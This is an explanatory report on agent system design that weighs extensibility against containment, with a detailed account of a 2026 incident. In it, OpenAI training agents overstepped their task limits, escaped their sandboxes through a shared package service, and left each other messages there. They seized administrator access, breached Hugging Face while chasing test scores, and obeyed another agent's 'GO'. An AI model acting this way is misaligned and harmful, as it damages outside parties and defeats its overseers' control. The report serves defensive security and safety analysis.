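The root of the utility tree is "utility", meaning how good the system is overall. Its branches are qualities such as security and modifiability, which divide into narrower concerns and end in scenarios. Each scenario describes one interaction with the system and has a measurable result, as the team's earlier scenario for the database tool did. One scenario in the online shop's tree is that credit card transactions are secure 99.999% of the time.

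The group rates each scenario high, medium or low for importance and for difficulty. Kazman and colleagues prefer three levels because they found that people can't reliably make finer distinctions. The evaluators use the ratings to decide where to spend their limited time. Building the tree can also change which qualities people consider important. The online shop's staff began with security and modifiability as the key qualities, then realised that performance and availability mattered too.

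The vote in step 7 tests whether the architects have understood what everyone else needs. The scenarios cover ordinary use, expected growth, such as a new tool, and extreme changes that nobody designed for. Each person gets votes equal to 30% of the number of scenarios, rounded up, so with 18 scenarios everyone has six votes and may put them all on one scenario. If the engineers vote for faster package installation while the architect's tree is mostly about data leaks, the team has found a disagreement that it should settle before it chooses a design.

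### Sensitivity points, trade-off points and risks

In steps 6 and 8, the evaluators look for the few design properties that determine whether a scenario succeeds. A sensitivity point is a property that strongly affects one quality, as the strength of a network's encryption affects the confidentiality of its messages. A trade-off point strongly affects more than one quality, usually in opposite directions. Encryption strength is also a trade-off point, because stronger encryption takes more processing time and may make an urgent message arrive late. In an agent system, the number of people who must approve a new tool is a trade-off point. With more approvers, someone is more likely to notice an unsafe tool, but every tool takes longer to add.

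A risk is a decision that may cause trouble, including an important decision that nobody has made yet. A non-risk is a decision that looks sound as long as its assumptions hold. By the end, the evaluators should have classified every sensitivity point and trade-off point as a risk or a non-risk.

In agent systems, a non-risk can quickly become a risk. For example, a new model may find harmful uses for a narrow access token that the system's designers had thought safe. A team should therefore record the assumption behind each non-risk and recheck it whenever the model changes.

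A full evaluation takes about three days of meetings, with a gap of several weeks after the first, and involves three to 50 people. *Evaluating an Architecture*, a set of slides for Bass, Clements and Kazman's textbook, compares an evaluation to an insurance policy and includes a lightweight version. That version would probably be enough for the 50-engineer team, whose security reviews take only a few hundred hours a year.

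### The evaluation of Mistral's Vibe

Vibe is a command-line coding agent from the French company Mistral. LLM-Coding's *Vibe Architecture* evaluates it with ATAM, using 11 scenarios. Three of them show different ways that ease of change and containment can interact.

In one scenario, a contributor connects Vibe to another company's models. The agent loop reaches every model through one interface, so the contributor can register the new provider behind that interface or write an adapter, without changing any files in the loop. LLM-Coding counts this as a non-risk because it found that no other quality suffers much.

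That is convincing for the code, but the scenario only measures how many files change. The new provider will also receive the agent's prompts, which may contain the company's source code. Check Point's researchers obtained a user's API key by changing the address Claude Code sent its requests to. A setting that makes providers easy to swap therefore needs a containment scenario too.

In another scenario, a developer downloads a project that contains hostile tools, hooks and agent definitions. Vibe loads none of them until the developer accepts a trust prompt, and it remembers the answer for that folder. LLM-Coding concludes that untrusted settings never load, though the developer must answer one prompt per new folder, and counts this as another non-risk.

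"Never" is a strong claim to base on documentation. Claude Code had a similar prompt, but the flaws described earlier let a project's commands run before the user answered it. Vibe also remembers the answer, so a hostile hook added in a later update to a trusted folder might load without a new prompt.

Vibe gives each tool a permission level, such as "ask" or "always", and a separate profile sets how independently the agent works. One profile allows file edits without a prompt but still requires approval for shell commands that change something. LLM-Coding describes this as a good design because developers can relax permissions for one kind of action without relaxing them for the other.

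When Vibe runs unattended, for example in an automated build, nobody can answer a prompt, so this mode forces a profile that treats every "ask" as "always". This turns off the main safeguard, which is asking the user for approval. If the model issues a command that deletes a folder and everything in it, only Vibe's checks on shell commands, mainly lists of allowed and forbidden commands, can stop it. Those checks always require approval for commands that use administrator rights, but by default no forbidden list covers other destructive commands.

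LLM-Coding describes this as a conflict between autonomy and safety, but it also affects ease of change. A developer who adds a tool and cautiously sets it to "ask" also allows it to run without approval in every unattended job.

### Why the evaluation could not choose

Mistral could leave unattended mode as it is, or make it refuse any action that would normally need approval. Refusing is safer, but automated jobs would fail whenever they needed such an action. The better choice depends on whether safety matters more than unattended work and which users Mistral most wants to serve.

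LLM-Coding found no agreed answer to either question. It provisionally ranked security first, ahead of usability, reliability and maintainability, because Vibe's README has the theme "Safety first" and the permission system is the most elaborate subsystem. But the amount of code in a feature only shows how much effort the developers put into it, which doesn't establish what they would give up to keep it. LLM-Coding therefore listed the missing ranking as the master risk and did not choose between the options.

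It could still have suggested an improvement. Mistral could recommend running unattended jobs in a disposable container with no valuable credentials, where a deleted folder does little harm. The jobs would still run, with less possible damage, so users would only have to decide whether the container was worth setting up. A team needs a ranking once it has run out of such improvements and has to give up some of one quality to get more of another.

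In a normal ATAM evaluation, the participants set the priorities. According to its *Mistral Vibe*, LLM-Coding reconstructed Vibe's documentation from the source code, and the ATAM evaluation is one of its reviews of that documentation. LLM-Coding mentions no involvement by Mistral. The evaluation names no evaluator and refers to what "the task asked for", which suggests that an AI agent wrote it. *From Legacy Code to Spec*, a guide to the same reconstruction method, also tells developers to install the method as a plugin for Claude Code.

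The documentation cites a file and line for each statement drawn from the code, so readers can check much of the evaluation's factual basis. This makes the finding about unattended mode fairly dependable. The conclusions about how well the safeguards work are weaker because LLM-Coding reports no attempt to break them, and the priorities are guesses.

### A utility tree for the 50-engineer team

The 50-engineer team can set its own priorities. A small utility tree for its agent might have these four scenarios:

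| Quality | Scenario | Measure | Importance, difficulty | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of change: tools | A developer adds a database tool for everyone | Ready within one working day; one file changed | High, medium | **What the database account can do (trade-off point)** |
| Ease of change: models | A developer switches to another model from the same vendor | One setting changed; no harness code changed; the agent passes its tests within a day | Medium, medium | Whether one adapter holds all the model-specific code |
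| Containment: data | A planted instruction tells the agent to copy and then delete customer records | It can read two named tables at most and change nothing | High, high | **What the database account can do (trade-off point)** |
| Containment: files | The agent deletes the wrong folder | Nothing outside the project changes; the developer recovers the files within ten minutes | High, low | How often the sandbox saves its state |

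The team's first scenario for the database tool allowed four hours. A security review now takes about that long, so the limit here is an eight-hour working day.

The tree shows that the two goals don't conflict everywhere. Switching models has no effect on either containment scenario, and saving the sandbox more often does not make a tool harder to add. The conflict is in the database account, where the team has four options. The times are invented and include the review:

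| Database account | Time to add the tool | What a planted instruction could do |
|---|---|---|
| The existing account, with full access | 4 hours | Read, change or delete anything |
| A new account that can read every table | 5 hours | Read everything |
| A new account that can read two tables | 7 hours | Read two tables |
| A new service that returns one customer's records at a time | 3 days | Read one customer's records per request |

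Only the account limited to two tables meets both measures. The one-customer service gives more protection than the team asked for, but takes too long. The team can therefore record its choice as a non-risk, assuming the database administrator keeps creating accounts within a few hours. The decision becomes a risk if the administrator goes on leave for two weeks.

The answer also depends on the limits the team sets. If it needed the tool within six hours, no account would meet both measures, and the team would have to relax one of them. The importance ratings would not help it choose which, because both scenarios are rated high.

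### What the builders of 70 projects chose

Hu examined which design decisions appear together in the 70 agent projects. The clearest association is between containers and policy engines, which check an agent's actions against a set of rules. Every project with container isolation had a policy engine, compared with 23% of the rest. Based on Hu's other figures, about 22 projects had containers, and about 11 of the other 48 had policy engines.

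These associations are descriptive, and Hu does not claim that one decision leads to the other. Companies with demanding customers may add both features. The features may also overlap, since anyone who sets up a container has to decide which files and network addresses it can reach, and a researcher might count those rules as part of a policy engine.

Like the tool-discovery figure discussed earlier, the summary figure for this pair must be wrong. Hu reports that 89% of all projects have both features, but only 31% have containers. The 100% and 23% could both be correct, but outsiders can't easily check them because Hu kept the underlying project records internal.

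Projects with more capable agents did not reliably have stronger safeguards, and some projects invested in safety early even though their agents could do little. Records of what agents did were especially weak. Of the 70 projects, 40% kept no record of security events and another 35% kept only simple text logs.

Hu also sorted the projects into five typical designs, three of which show how builders combined ease of change with containment:

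| Typical design | Share of projects | How developers add tools | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight tool | 21.4% | In the source code or with a marker on a function | None, or a basic command filter |
| Balanced command-line framework | 25.7% | Through MCP or with a marker on a function | Separate processes and a command filter |
| Enterprise system | 10.0% | Through plugins with their own versions, and MCP | Containers, policy engines and audit records |

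The projects in the middle row made tools easy to add but did not isolate them strongly. The enterprise systems did both, but Hu describes them as needing much more infrastructure and administration, and they made up only seven of the 70 projects. The categories are loose, since Hu gives OpenClaw as an example of the balanced framework but elsewhere rates its safety mechanisms as enterprise-level.

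### What ATAM leaves out

ATAM can show the 50-engineer team that the database account affects both goals, but not how many hours of delay are worth accepting to keep one more table out of reach. Kazman and colleagues intended it to locate risks, and they consider solving them a separate job. *AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which Kazman co-authored, notes that ATAM does not explicitly consider cost. The Cost Benefit Analysis Method, a later extension of ATAM, adds costs and benefits. The benefit of containment is a reduction in expected loss, which somebody has to estimate.

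Lu and colleagues also think that agents do not fit the original method well. An architect normally fixes a system's structure in advance, but an agent chooses its steps and tools as it works, and may even decide whether to favour low cost or convenience. The architect's main job is then to set limits on the agent's choices. Because the agent keeps changing, the team also has to repeat the evaluation after release.

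AgentArcEval adds this continuing review to ATAM and provides template scenarios for 11 qualities. The security template measures how long it takes to detect a vulnerability and recover from an attack, and the safety template includes the percentage of unsafe events avoided. No template covers how easily developers can change the agent, since the adaptability template is about an agent that learns from feedback. A team using only these templates would therefore examine just the containment side of the conflict.

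Lu and colleagues tried the method on Luna, an assistant for tax professionals. The participants chose seven qualities, including privacy but not security or safety. They considered cost only informally. For example, they had decided to collect new tax rulings weekly instead of daily to balance accuracy against cost, but the account gives no figures for either.

The lack of shared benchmarks that Rashidi found makes the trade-off even harder to weigh. None of the 11 papers on isolation or access control tested the two kinds of design against each other, so an architect choosing between a virtual machine and expiring permissions must rely largely on judgement, and two careful evaluators could disagree. A useful benchmark would run the same attacks and legitimate tasks on each design and on the two combined, then count the attacks stopped and the tasks completed. A team could run a small version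 on its own agent with a few dozen cases.

### Evaluations by AI agents

Many organisations skip architecture evaluations because they take too long. In *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026) tested whether AI agents could do them instead. They collected 39 published evaluations by people, 18 using ATAM and 21 using SAAM, an older method that deals mainly with modifiability. Four agents played the customer, the manager, the architect and the evaluation team, and exchanged their work through a shared file. For example, the manager might propose a scenario, and the architect could reject it if the system's constraints made it impossible.

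The reported ratings of 4.5 out of 5 for relevance and 3.9 for completeness come from different systems. Human evaluators gave the 4.5 to Gemini 3 Flash with ATAM and the 3.9 to Claude 4.5 Sonnet with SAAM. Completeness here means how many of the critical points found by the human evaluators the agents also found. With ATAM, it was only 3.2 to 3.6, depending on the model.

Two of the three researchers gave these ratings, so independent architects might give lower ones. The agents also worked from tidy summaries of published papers, with no missing documents or disagreements between people to deal with, and the models' training data may have included some of the original evaluations. Newer models would probably score higher, but they would still need the missing information.

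The savings are still large. The most expensive model cost about $0.40 per run, and the ATAM runs took two to five minutes on average. Kakran and colleagues estimate that a traditional ATAM evaluation takes three to four person-weeks and costs $5,000 to $10,000. The agents also found some points that people had missed, such as a scenario about the time and cost of realistic missile simulations in a military war game.

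Their main weakness was setting priorities. They listed minor problems beside critical ones because they lacked information about what mattered to the business. The same problem arose in the Vibe evaluation. Kakran and colleagues recommend using them to write a first draft for a human architect. The 50-engineer team could have agents draft new scenarios with little effort whenever somebody proposes a tool, but the engineers, the database administrator and whoever is responsible for customer data should rate the scenarios' importance.

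## How a failure spreads through a whole system

A failure is local if it stays in the task or component where it began. If the 50-engineer team's agent deletes the wrong folder, one developer loses a workspace and restores it from a saved copy. A failure is system-wide if it reaches shared systems or other organisations. An agent that leaks the password for a production database puts every customer's records at risk, including those unrelated to its task.

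OpenAI describes a local failure in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. During training, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular update time on a practice social media site. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent explored its environment, took full control of its own test machine and changed the time from there. This went well beyond the task, but the site ran only inside that environment, so the change affected nobody else.

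Even when a sandbox confines the damage from one run, the model can retain what it learned from that run. In this case, the training process rewarded the agent for succeeding, which made the model more likely to do the same sort of thing again. OpenAI found that such probing increased during one of the training runs behind the model that later attacked Hugging Face.

### Four conditions for spread

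Shared services connect sandboxes that look separate. If every agent can write to the same cache, package service or database, one agent can influence the others without escaping its own sandbox.

Reusable credentials let a failure spread from one system to the next. If a password works from any machine and stays valid for months, a thief can use it as easily as its owner can. The blogger dyb argues in *everyone took the wrong lesson from the hugging face breach* that a company's real blast radius is its network of credentials, since each stolen credential may open a system that holds more.

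Many copies of one model tend to fail in the same way. If 50 agents run the same model, they may all follow the same planted instruction or find the same gap in a boundary, whereas 50 human contractors would probably make different mistakes.

Late detection gives the other conditions more time to cause harm. Suppose each of the 50-engineer team's 500 daily runs has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If the runs share nothing, two or three of the 2,500 runs in a working week will get out, on average. If a run can leave instructions where others will read them, every run after the first escape can use the same way out. The chance that at least one run has found it by the end of the week is 1 − 0.999^2500, or about 92%.

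### How one package service joined separate runs

All four conditions were present in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI trained and tested its models in containers, one for each run, and controlled their network access separately. The containers installed packages through Artifactory, the internal package service, so agents could get what they needed without anyone changing their containers. This was also a security measure, because the containers did not have to contact public registries directly.

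The runs were supposed to be separate and offline, but all of them could reach Artifactory, which, like any live package proxy, had its own internet connection. Many runs used it, often with the same login, and agents found that they could store files there as well as install packages.

The trouble started with tasks that were impossible as set. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, and probed Artifactory because it was one of the few things it could reach. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it.

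The main events follow, from the technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Left and found notes in the package service | Nothing yet |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team noticed some of this activity at about this time |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the service | Staff investigated an alert, traced it to a security test and advised that the test need not stop |
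| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | No response until July 19 |
| July 10–13 | Found exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke into the company's systems | No response until July 19 |
| July 19–21 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Detected unusual activity, stopped the tests, traced the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

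The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for answers elsewhere. Most already had the answer they needed, but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checked how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

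### Missed warnings

Almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the alert on July 19. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

The June 27 decision is harder to explain as a failure of communication. The responders correctly worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, but still advised against stopping the run. In a test of hacking ability, an attack on nearby systems may have looked like a sign that the test was working. A team that runs such tests needs to decide beforehand which behaviour should make it stop a test.

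The July 4 outage, which finally led to a closer look, happened only because the agents had sent Artifactory more traffic than it could handle. If they had used it less, they might have kept their administrator access for longer.

OpenAI then blocked the flaws it had found and removed the shared login from new runs. But the rebuilt service still had an internet connection, and agents in different runs could use the service to exchange messages. Agents reached the internet again about a day after testing resumed. OpenAI had also trained the research model while the first message board existed, so clearing the board did not remove the model's habit of using one.

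The failure even spread between runs that did not overlap. On July 19, a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) points out that anyone in the environment could still read this material after the cleanup.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which a model reads other models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the responders in June let the run continue.

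Like OpenAI, Anthropic dismissed some warnings. Alderson's *ai safety vs security* quotes an August statement in which Anthropic said its reviewers had sometimes treated correct alerts about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. Both companies seem to have struggled with the number of false alarms, and Alderson concludes that detecting a problem does not contain it.

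### How far the damage reached

Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained administrator-level access to a cluster. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and obtained credentials for the company's cloud services and internal messaging. In under 13 hours, they went from having access to one small part of one cluster to having administrative control across several. At OpenAI, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster and could read credentials for other internal services.

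The attack also affected other companies. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports four compromised services in total. One was a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. According to Modal, its isolation held, so the agents controlled the customer's container but not the platform around it. This part of the attack stayed local because the container had a strong boundary and no privileged route to Modal's systems.

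If the attacker had tampered with Hugging Face's public models or datasets, the failure could have spread to the many other organisations that download them. Hugging Face had seen no sign of tampering with these files or its wider software supply chain, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it was never merged or released. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products.

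Much of what let the failure spread did little to make packages easier to install. Agents only need to read from a package service, so OpenAI could have stopped them from writing to it without slowing installation. Giving each run its own short-lived login would have taken some engineering work but would not have slowed the agents. The internet connection did involve a trade-off, because without it somebody has to copy in new packages, as with the reviewed package store described earlier.

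### What the response cost

OpenAI quickly gave up the convenience that Artifactory had provided. On July 20, it blocked ExploitGym and cut off all outgoing network access for research containers. It required each container to run in a small virtual machine and later removed Artifactory from these environments. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the model that drove the attack.

OpenAI also slowed its wider research. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. The company said this had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

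The phrase doesn't say how large the slowdown was, and the incident was not the only reason for it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI would probably have strengthened its boundaries for Astra anyway, so the attack accounts for only part of the slowdown.

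Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI замедлила обучение своих сильнейших моделей на две недели*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, puts OpenAI's training slowdown at two weeks and the additional computing needed for monitoring at 20%. The two-week figure proved too low, because the largest run was still on hold on August 26.

In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The technical report had already warned of such errors. Environments change quickly, and several apparently unrelated changes over a few weeks can together open an unintended gap. The easier a system is to change, the more often its owners need to check that the boundary still holds, so OpenAI plans to have its own models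 attack its research environments regularly.

On October 23, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" for these models, protected by several layers of isolation. When the company used its strongest models to test the new boundaries, the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. It is better for a company to find such routes in its own tests, but the results show that even a well-funded security overhaul had not produced a boundary that needed no further testing.

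The layers help only if they can fail independently. If each of three layers fails against one attack in 100, and the failures are independent, all three fail against one in a million. If all three rely on the same service, a flaw in it may defeat them together, and the combined failure rate rises towards one in 100. OpenAI's plan therefore puts one set of network controls around each sandbox and a separate set around the whole cluster.

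Hugging Face had to deal with a failure that began in another company's test. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution, tightened controls on its clusters, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, but that figure is not an estimate of the damage.

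It is unclear how much of this regulators could hold OpenAI responsible for. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the European Union's AI rules may not cover the internal research model that OpenAI blames. If they don't, a company could face less regulation for a test that harms outsiders than for a released product that does the same.

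### Was it an ordinary security failure?

Horatau thinks most security engineers would recognise the incident as a failure of segregation, the practice of keeping systems apart so that an intruder in one cannot reach the others. Designers of web browsers and other modern sandboxes assume that something will eventually break out. OpenAI instead trusted one layer of isolation and left a shared service inside it. In Horatau's view, almost everything OpenAI's report presents as an ability of the model depended just as much on the environment.

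Agents did not need a security flaw to use the message board, because they could write to it with the login they had been given for packages. On July 19, agents exploited a flaw in the operating system of an OpenAI machine. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that this flaw had been public for weeks. A careful company would have dealt with both problems whether its containers held agents or human testers.

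The agents also found and combined previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could not have patched these in advance. As Horatau points out, it could have set up its systems so that one unknown flaw was not enough for an attack to succeed. But defending against an attacker that keeps finding new flaws takes more than standard precautions.

Many AI safety researchers see the incident mainly as a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. Some agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task and did it anyway. Others saw the message board and refused to take part. OpenAI later found that a model could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and harness from the company's products.

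That is a large improvement, but it would not be enough on its own if runs can share what they find. In the example of the 50-engineer team, it would cut each run's chance of finding a way out from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Over a year of 110,000 runs, the chance that at least one succeeds would still be about 67%. If that run can pass its method to others, the better behaviour will mostly have delayed the failure.

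Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the two camps. They agree that known controls would have prevented the attack, but they do not think controlling agents is a solved problem, because the controls will have to improve as the agents do. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment, and they want lawmakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

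Kapoor and Narayanan find some reassurance in how the incident came to light, since the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. Platformer's columnist is less reassured. In *A big week for AI denialism*, he complains that few people seemed ready to accept what the attack implied, and calls it the first publicly known case of an autonomous agent system planning and carrying out such an attack. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Both views fit the facts, but the agents' poor concealment is little comfort when OpenAI still missed the activity for weeks.

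Some of the disagreement is about language. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar objects to accounts of "agent civilizations" and would prefer something closer to a plane crash report. A plain description such as "separate runs could write to the same service" is more useful to a system designer than "agents formed a society" because it identifies something to fix.

### Would an air gap be enough?

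Two security executives told Alspach that companies should now consider an air gap, a physical separation from the internet and other computer systems, when they test models with strong hacking skills. Harpreet Sidhu of Accenture said that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore", and Andrew Scott of Todyl said that developers of such models have a responsibility to protect outsiders. Both companies sell security services, but the incident supports the recommendation, because agents with no internet connection could not have reached Hugging Face.

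If OpenAI had air-gapped the whole research environment but kept the shared package service inside it, agents could still have left each other messages, pooled their discoveries and taken over the research cluster. The air gap would have confined the failure to OpenAI's network, which would have been much better for everyone else, but the failure would still have spread through OpenAI's whole system.

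*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) notes that attackers can also sometimes breach air gaps with ingenuity or some help from a person. Somebody has to carry packages in and results out, and each transfer across the gap needs its own check.

Virtual machines have limits too. The test that Schneier quotes showed that even harmless-looking features, such as a display, give an agent more to attack. Removing whatever the agent does not need reduces this risk, but it also makes the machine harder to adapt when the next task needs a display.

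For most companies, a full air gap would obstruct work far more than it would improve security, because an ordinary coding agent has to fetch packages, read documentation and submit code. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends concentrating control on actions that are external or destructive and leaving routine, reversible ones almost free of friction. Docker sells containers, so the advice suits its business, but it matches what the misuse reports showed about approval fatigue. The case for an air gap is strongest when a company is testing how well a model can attack computers and has switched off some of the model's safeguards for the test.

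### Isolated agents that read the same text

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes a problem that stronger sandboxing of each agent would not solve. The agents had separate sandboxes, but the instructions they left in a shared package cache changed what other agents did. Willison (2026) quotes Green comparing this to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. A worm made of text would need an instruction that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the instruction on. It could spread through email, Slack and shared documents between agents that belong to different people and run in different sandboxes.

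During the attack, one agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not authorise harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued, although the sender had no authority to give it.

Green acknowledges that nobody has yet seen such a worm outside research, although OpenAI's researchers have shown that planted instructions can copy themselves between agents. Some agents refused to join the attack, which suggests that a worm would not infect every agent it reached. But it could still spread, because if each infected agent writes to 20 others and one in ten obeys, each infection produces two more.

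OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This should lower the share of agents that obey. If that share fell below one in 20 in this example, each infected agent would infect fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak would die out. Architects can also reduce the number of agents each infected agent reaches by limiting where an agent may post and who reads its posts.

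The 50-engineer team has the same exposure on a smaller scale. Its agents all read one code repository and one bug tracker, and a comment written by one agent may later become part of another's prompt. Running each agent in its own virtual machine would leave that route open. The team could label text that agents wrote, stop agents from posting outside their current project, and require a person's approval before an agent acts on another agent's request. Requiring approval would slow some useful cooperation, so it makes sense to require it only for actions the team could not reverse.

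## When the expected loss justifies the overhead

No company can afford every control, so at some point it has to ask whether a particular boundary is worth what it costs. The usual test compares the boundary's yearly overhead, C, with the amount it takes off the expected loss. The calculation needs four estimates:

- **p** is the yearly chance of a failure able to spread through the system.
- **q** is the chance that the boundary then fails to stop it.
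- **L** is the loss if the failure spreads.
- **l** is the loss if the boundary contains it.

Without the boundary, the expected loss is pL a year. With it, the failure still happens with probability p, but it costs L only if the boundary fails and l otherwise. The expected loss is then p[qL + (1 − q)l]. Subtracting one from the other gives the boundary's yearly benefit:

pL − p[qL + (1 − q)l] = p(1 − q)(L − l)

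The boundary pays for itself when C is less than this. Rearranging gives the break-even probability, the yearly chance of failure above which the boundary repays its overhead:

break-even p = C / [(1 − q)(L − l)]

Because the benefit is a product, one factor near zero can make the whole benefit small. For example, if a strong container holds the production password, a failure inside it does almost as much damage as one that spreads, so L − l is close to zero and the container's strength hardly matters.

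### A team of 50 and a lone prototype

Suppose the 50-engineer team is considering a package of controls. All figures here are invented. Each engineer costs $200,000 a year and would lose 4% of their time, or $400,000 across the team. Extra computing costs $150,000, so C is $550,000. The table compares a strong and a weak version of the package with a single developer's prototype that runs on made-up data. That developer also loses 4% of their time but needs no extra computing.

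| | Team, strong boundary | Team, weak boundary | Lone prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| q | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| L | $30 million | $30 million | $20,000 |
| l | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0 |
| Yearly benefit | $708,000 | $354,000 | $1,600 |
| Yearly overhead | $550,000 | $550,000 | $8,000 |
| Break-even p | 2.3% | 4.7% | 50% |

The strong boundary saves the team a net $158,000 a year. The weak one costs the same but stops only two failures in five, so it loses money. When p is 3%, a boundary has to hold at least 62% of the time to justify its $550,000 cost.

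The prototype is more than three times as likely to fail, but there is so little to lose that the full package would be a waste. The developer can still justify about 14 hours of work a year on containment, and turning on a process sandbox takes much less.

### Better than nothing is a low bar

A boundary that passes the test is better than no boundary, but the company may still be spending too much. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, calculated how much a company should spend to protect one set of information. In their model, each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before. The company should stop spending when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by one dollar.

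Gordon and Loeb tried two families of curves for how risk falls with spending. In one of them, every extra dollar removes the same percentage of whatever risk remains. If a company spends z, the share of the original risk left over is e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The net benefit is then:

pL(1 − e^(−kz)) − z

This is largest when z = ln(kpL)/k. The best spending as a share of the expected loss pL is then ln(x)/x, where x = kpL. That share never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%. The other family has the same ceiling, but for some of its curves the maximum is only 25%.

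The team's expected loss without a boundary is 3% of $30 million, or $900,000, so the ceiling is about $331,000. The package costs $550,000. If risk really did fall along one of these curves, and the curve passed through the package's cost and benefit, the team could do better by spending less:

| | Yearly spending | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The package | $550,000 | $158,000 |
| Best spending, if each dollar removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk | $330,000 | $214,000 |
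| Best spending, on a curve from the other family (β = 1) | $217,000 | $316,000 |

A team can usually split a package of controls into parts, even though some individual controls, such as a virtual machine, can't be divided. Suppose a restricted database account and a credential proxy cost $100,000 a year and would stop half of the failures, a benefit of $442,500. Adding the virtual machine and the reviewed package store costs another $450,000 and raises the share of failures stopped from 50% to 80%, which is worth only $265,500. The package as a whole passes the test because the net gain from the first part exceeds the net loss from the second. The team should buy the account and the proxy, and look for a cheaper way to get the additional protection.

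Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information is not always the best place to spend money. In one of their examples, with $400,000 at stake, no spending was worthwhile if an attack had less than about a 10% chance of succeeding, because there was little risk to remove, or more than about a 70% chance, because removing the risk cost too much. An agent that has to read strangers' messages and post to dozens of outside sites may fall in the high range. Keeping secrets away from it would probably cost less than policing every site.

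### How far to trust the 37% figure

Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% figure only for their two families of curves, though security managers often quote it as a rule. They assumed a company that faces one threat in one period, cares only about average outcomes and can adjust its spending smoothly. They also assumed the company already has some security in place, so new spending brings no new fixed costs. Fixed costs raise the ceiling by their full amount. If all $150,000 of the team's computing were a fixed cost, the ceiling would be about $481,000, which is still less than the package costs.

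Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for every curve that meets their general conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that it does not. It constructs curves that meet all of the conditions but for which the best level of spending is up to 50% of the expected loss. With one technical condition relaxed, the figure can come arbitrarily close to 100%. These curves describe threats that enough money can remove completely. If every dollar removes about the same amount of risk until none is left, it makes sense to keep spending until the risk is gone. Some agent controls work this way. A company that moves its credentials out of its sandboxes one at a time gets a similar benefit from each move, and after the last one there are no credentials left in the sandboxes to steal.

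Willemson also credits Kjell Hausken with earlier counterexamples. Some of them use an S-shaped curve, where the first dollars spent achieve little. That curve may fit isolation better than either of the original families, because a boundary with one unchecked route out may stop almost nothing until somebody closes that route.

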